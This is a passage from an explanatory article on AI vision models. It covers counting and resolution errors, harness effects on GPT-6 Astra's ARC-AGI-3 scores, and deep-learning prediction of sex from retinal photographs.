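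A picture of a five-legged wolf showed the opposite pattern. The model still answered "four" with the counting edit alone, but answered "five" in every run with the finer view alone. Vo and colleagues' measure would classify the original errors on both pictures as bias, but the model apparently couldn't make out the wolf's legs well enough. Zhang and colleagues selected these examples from questions where their method succeeded, so the examples show that both causes exist but not how common each one is.

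Enlarging a picture helps the model because the model cuts every picture into pieces of a fixed size, even though enlarging adds no information about the scene, by the data-processing inequality. In one BabyVision puzzle, the squares of a grid were about 22 pixels wide and the pieces about 30, so each piece mixed parts of neighbouring squares. The model's counts of the black squares ranged from 52 to 64. When each piece covered less of the grid, the model counted correctly, 58, in all five runs. Vo and colleagues found that resolution made little difference to the 2025 models, perhaps because those models seldom got as far as counting.

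The edited model's average rose on all ten benchmarks in the study, so these errors look mostly like removable faults. The finer view needs more computing, however, because it represents the wolf picture with 2,124 pieces instead of 84, and a system with a fixed computing budget might have to give up something else. The evidence for the gain on altered images is also less general than the evidence for the gain on the five other tests, because the researchers developed their edits on questions from the same benchmark, though with different pictures. Many errors remain even after the edits, which raised accuracy on VisuLogic, a test of visual logic, from 34 to only 45 per cent.

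### What to keep during a long game

A model that acts over many steps also has to keep track of what it has already seen. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with game-like environments without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all the environments.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI designed for managing context, the material a model has available when it chooses its next step.

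As a game goes on, the record of earlier screens and moves grows, and the harness may have to shorten or drop parts of it. If it drops the one move that revealed a rule, the model can recover the rule only by experimenting again. The harness can therefore limit performance even when the model could have used the lost information. The two scores suggest that much of Astra's shortfall under the Standard harness came from such losses, and that a better harness removed that part of the shortfall.

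The two scores aren't directly comparable, however. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, so the foundation uses that score for comparisons. The other score measures Astra together with software suited to it, and a rival might also have gained from equally suitable software. Both results date from the same day, so the difference doesn't reflect progress over time. The totals also don't show which feature helped. To find out, researchers would have to switch the features on one at a time and repeat the test with other models.

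### What people overlook in a photograph

Machines can also find information in images that people miss. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network on retinal photographs from more than 280,000 patients (*Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, 2018). Eye doctors had no way to tell a patient's sex from these photographs. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network could tell which was which 97 per cent of the time.

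Later tests confirmed that models can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, but less accurately in some cases. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model that was right for 86.5 per cent of new pictures from the same British database and 78.6 per cent of 252 pictures from an eye hospital. It did worse when disease affected the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, which suggests that some of the cues it uses lie there.

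Eye doctors can learn part of the skill they lacked, since the information was in pictures they could already see. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) studied which regions influenced a network, listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes, and tested these on two further sets of photographs. Five held up, including longer and more branched blood vessels in men. A group of 26 ophthalmologists who had performed at chance improved significantly after learning about these features.

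This doesn't prove that the network relies on those five differences, because several cues may occur together and a network could use any of them. A good score doesn't show which cue it used, just as a wrong count of a wolf's legs doesn't show whether the model failed to see or failed to count. Sensitivity to fine detail is also a risk, since Yang and colleagues include errors caused by tiny pixel changes among the illusions that only machines have. To find out which cue a network uses, researchers could alter only the blood vessels in a photograph and check whether the answer changes.
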